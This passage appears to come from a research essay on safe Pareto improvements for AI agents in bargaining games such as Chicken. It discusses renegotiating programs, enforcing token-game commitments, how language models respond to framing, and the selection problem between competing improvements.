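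More rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a higher floor, even if each round must improve on the last. Suppose each agent expects that if it concedes only a little, the other will concede almost everything in the final round. Both then make tiny concessions in every round and finish barely above 1. The floor is therefore the best guarantee possible without further assumptions about the agents' beliefs. Clifton's suggestion of settling clashes through layers of further bargaining has the same limit.

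How much the floor helps depends on the dispute. In Chicken, it replaces a disaster with a modest loss. In the patent dispute, an agent gets 30 whether it gives way completely or goes to court, so the floor adds nothing.

The guarantee also takes each agent's beliefs about its rival as given, but those beliefs might change if everyone knew that programs renegotiated. If renegotiation gave each player 1 after every collision in Chicken, daring would never be worse than swerving, and principals might all choose programs that dare by default. Each player would then get 1, which is better than −9 but worse than the 8/3 that each expects when both choose at random in the original game. Token games avoid this problem because they keep the differences between payoffs in proportion.

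### Would the agents keep to the agreement?

All these schemes depend on the agents keeping their commitments. In Chicken with Concede, B has to concede before it receives anything, although swerving would give it a higher payoff. A then has to hand over part of its 8. The same kinds of promises failed in CT-Bench when nobody enforced them. Two companies could secure such a deal with an ordinary contract or by depositing the money in advance.

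If both players write down "dare", they have promised to hold a lottery that may end in a real collision. This promise is harder to enforce because both would then rather cancel the agreement and swerve. If they expect to be able to do that, writing down "dare" is no longer dangerous, and the token game no longer gives them the incentives of the original. The contract therefore has to bind them even when they both want to cancel it. An outside bettor helps, because the holder of the security loses 24 if the players break their promise and so has a strong reason to sue.

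Renegotiating programs have even stricter requirements. Each must be able to read the other's code exactly and recognise that it belongs to the right family of programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. They suggest combining their programs with devices for disclosing private information, but leave that to future work. They also warn that when one player moves first, its willingness to renegotiate could reveal information.

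### Do agents play equivalent games the same way?

The case for a token game depends on the players treating it like the original. This is reasonable to expect of an agent that cares only about payoffs, because the two games have the same best responses and equilibria. But Chicken has more than one equilibrium, and players may choose between them using details that the payoffs don't capture.

Language models seem to be sensitive to such details, since the ones that Cobben and colleagues tested cooperated much less without a story. An agent that is careful in a naval standoff might be reckless when it only has to write a word on a piece of paper.

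The token version can leave agents better off even if it makes them somewhat more reckless. Two agents that always swerve in the original Chicken get 3 each. If each dares with probability *r* in the token version, they average 4 − 6*r*², which is worse than 3 only if *r* is above about 0.41. But this improvement is not safe in the strict sense, because it depends on how much the agents' behaviour changes.

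Developers could make the assumption true by building agents that translate the token game back into the original game, decide what they would have done there, and write down the matching move. The three-step method for surrogate goals already works this way. Each side would still have to check that the other's agent did the same.

### Which improvement should they choose?

Most games that allow one safe improvement allow many, and the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem. In Chicken with Concede, suppose A is confident B will swerve. The agreement in the table leaves A's payoff at 5, so A sees little benefit in it. A would prefer an agreement that adds 2 to its own payoff in every outcome and nothing to B's, which is also a safe improvement and would give A 7. If B is just as confident that A will swerve, B will want the 2 for itself.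 Each agreement is safe whatever the players believe, but their beliefs affect which one they want.

An improvement that benefits only one player raises a similar problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a version of Chicken in which A gets 6 instead of 5 when only A dares. The best token game with payments raises A's payoff from a collision from −9 to −6 but doesn't benefit B. A purely self-interested B has no reason to refuse or to sign, and might hold out for a separate payment. A spiteful B would refuse.

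The random games suggest that compromise is usually worthwhile. When both players could gain from a token game with payments but wanted different versions, the Nash bargaining solution gave each an average of 62 percent of its largest possible gain. That calculation assumes both players know what each version is worth to the other. In practice, those values depend on how each player expects the game to go, and each has a reason to exaggerate its confidence to get better terms. If the players can't agree on an improvement, they play the original game, in which each still loses 9 in a collision.
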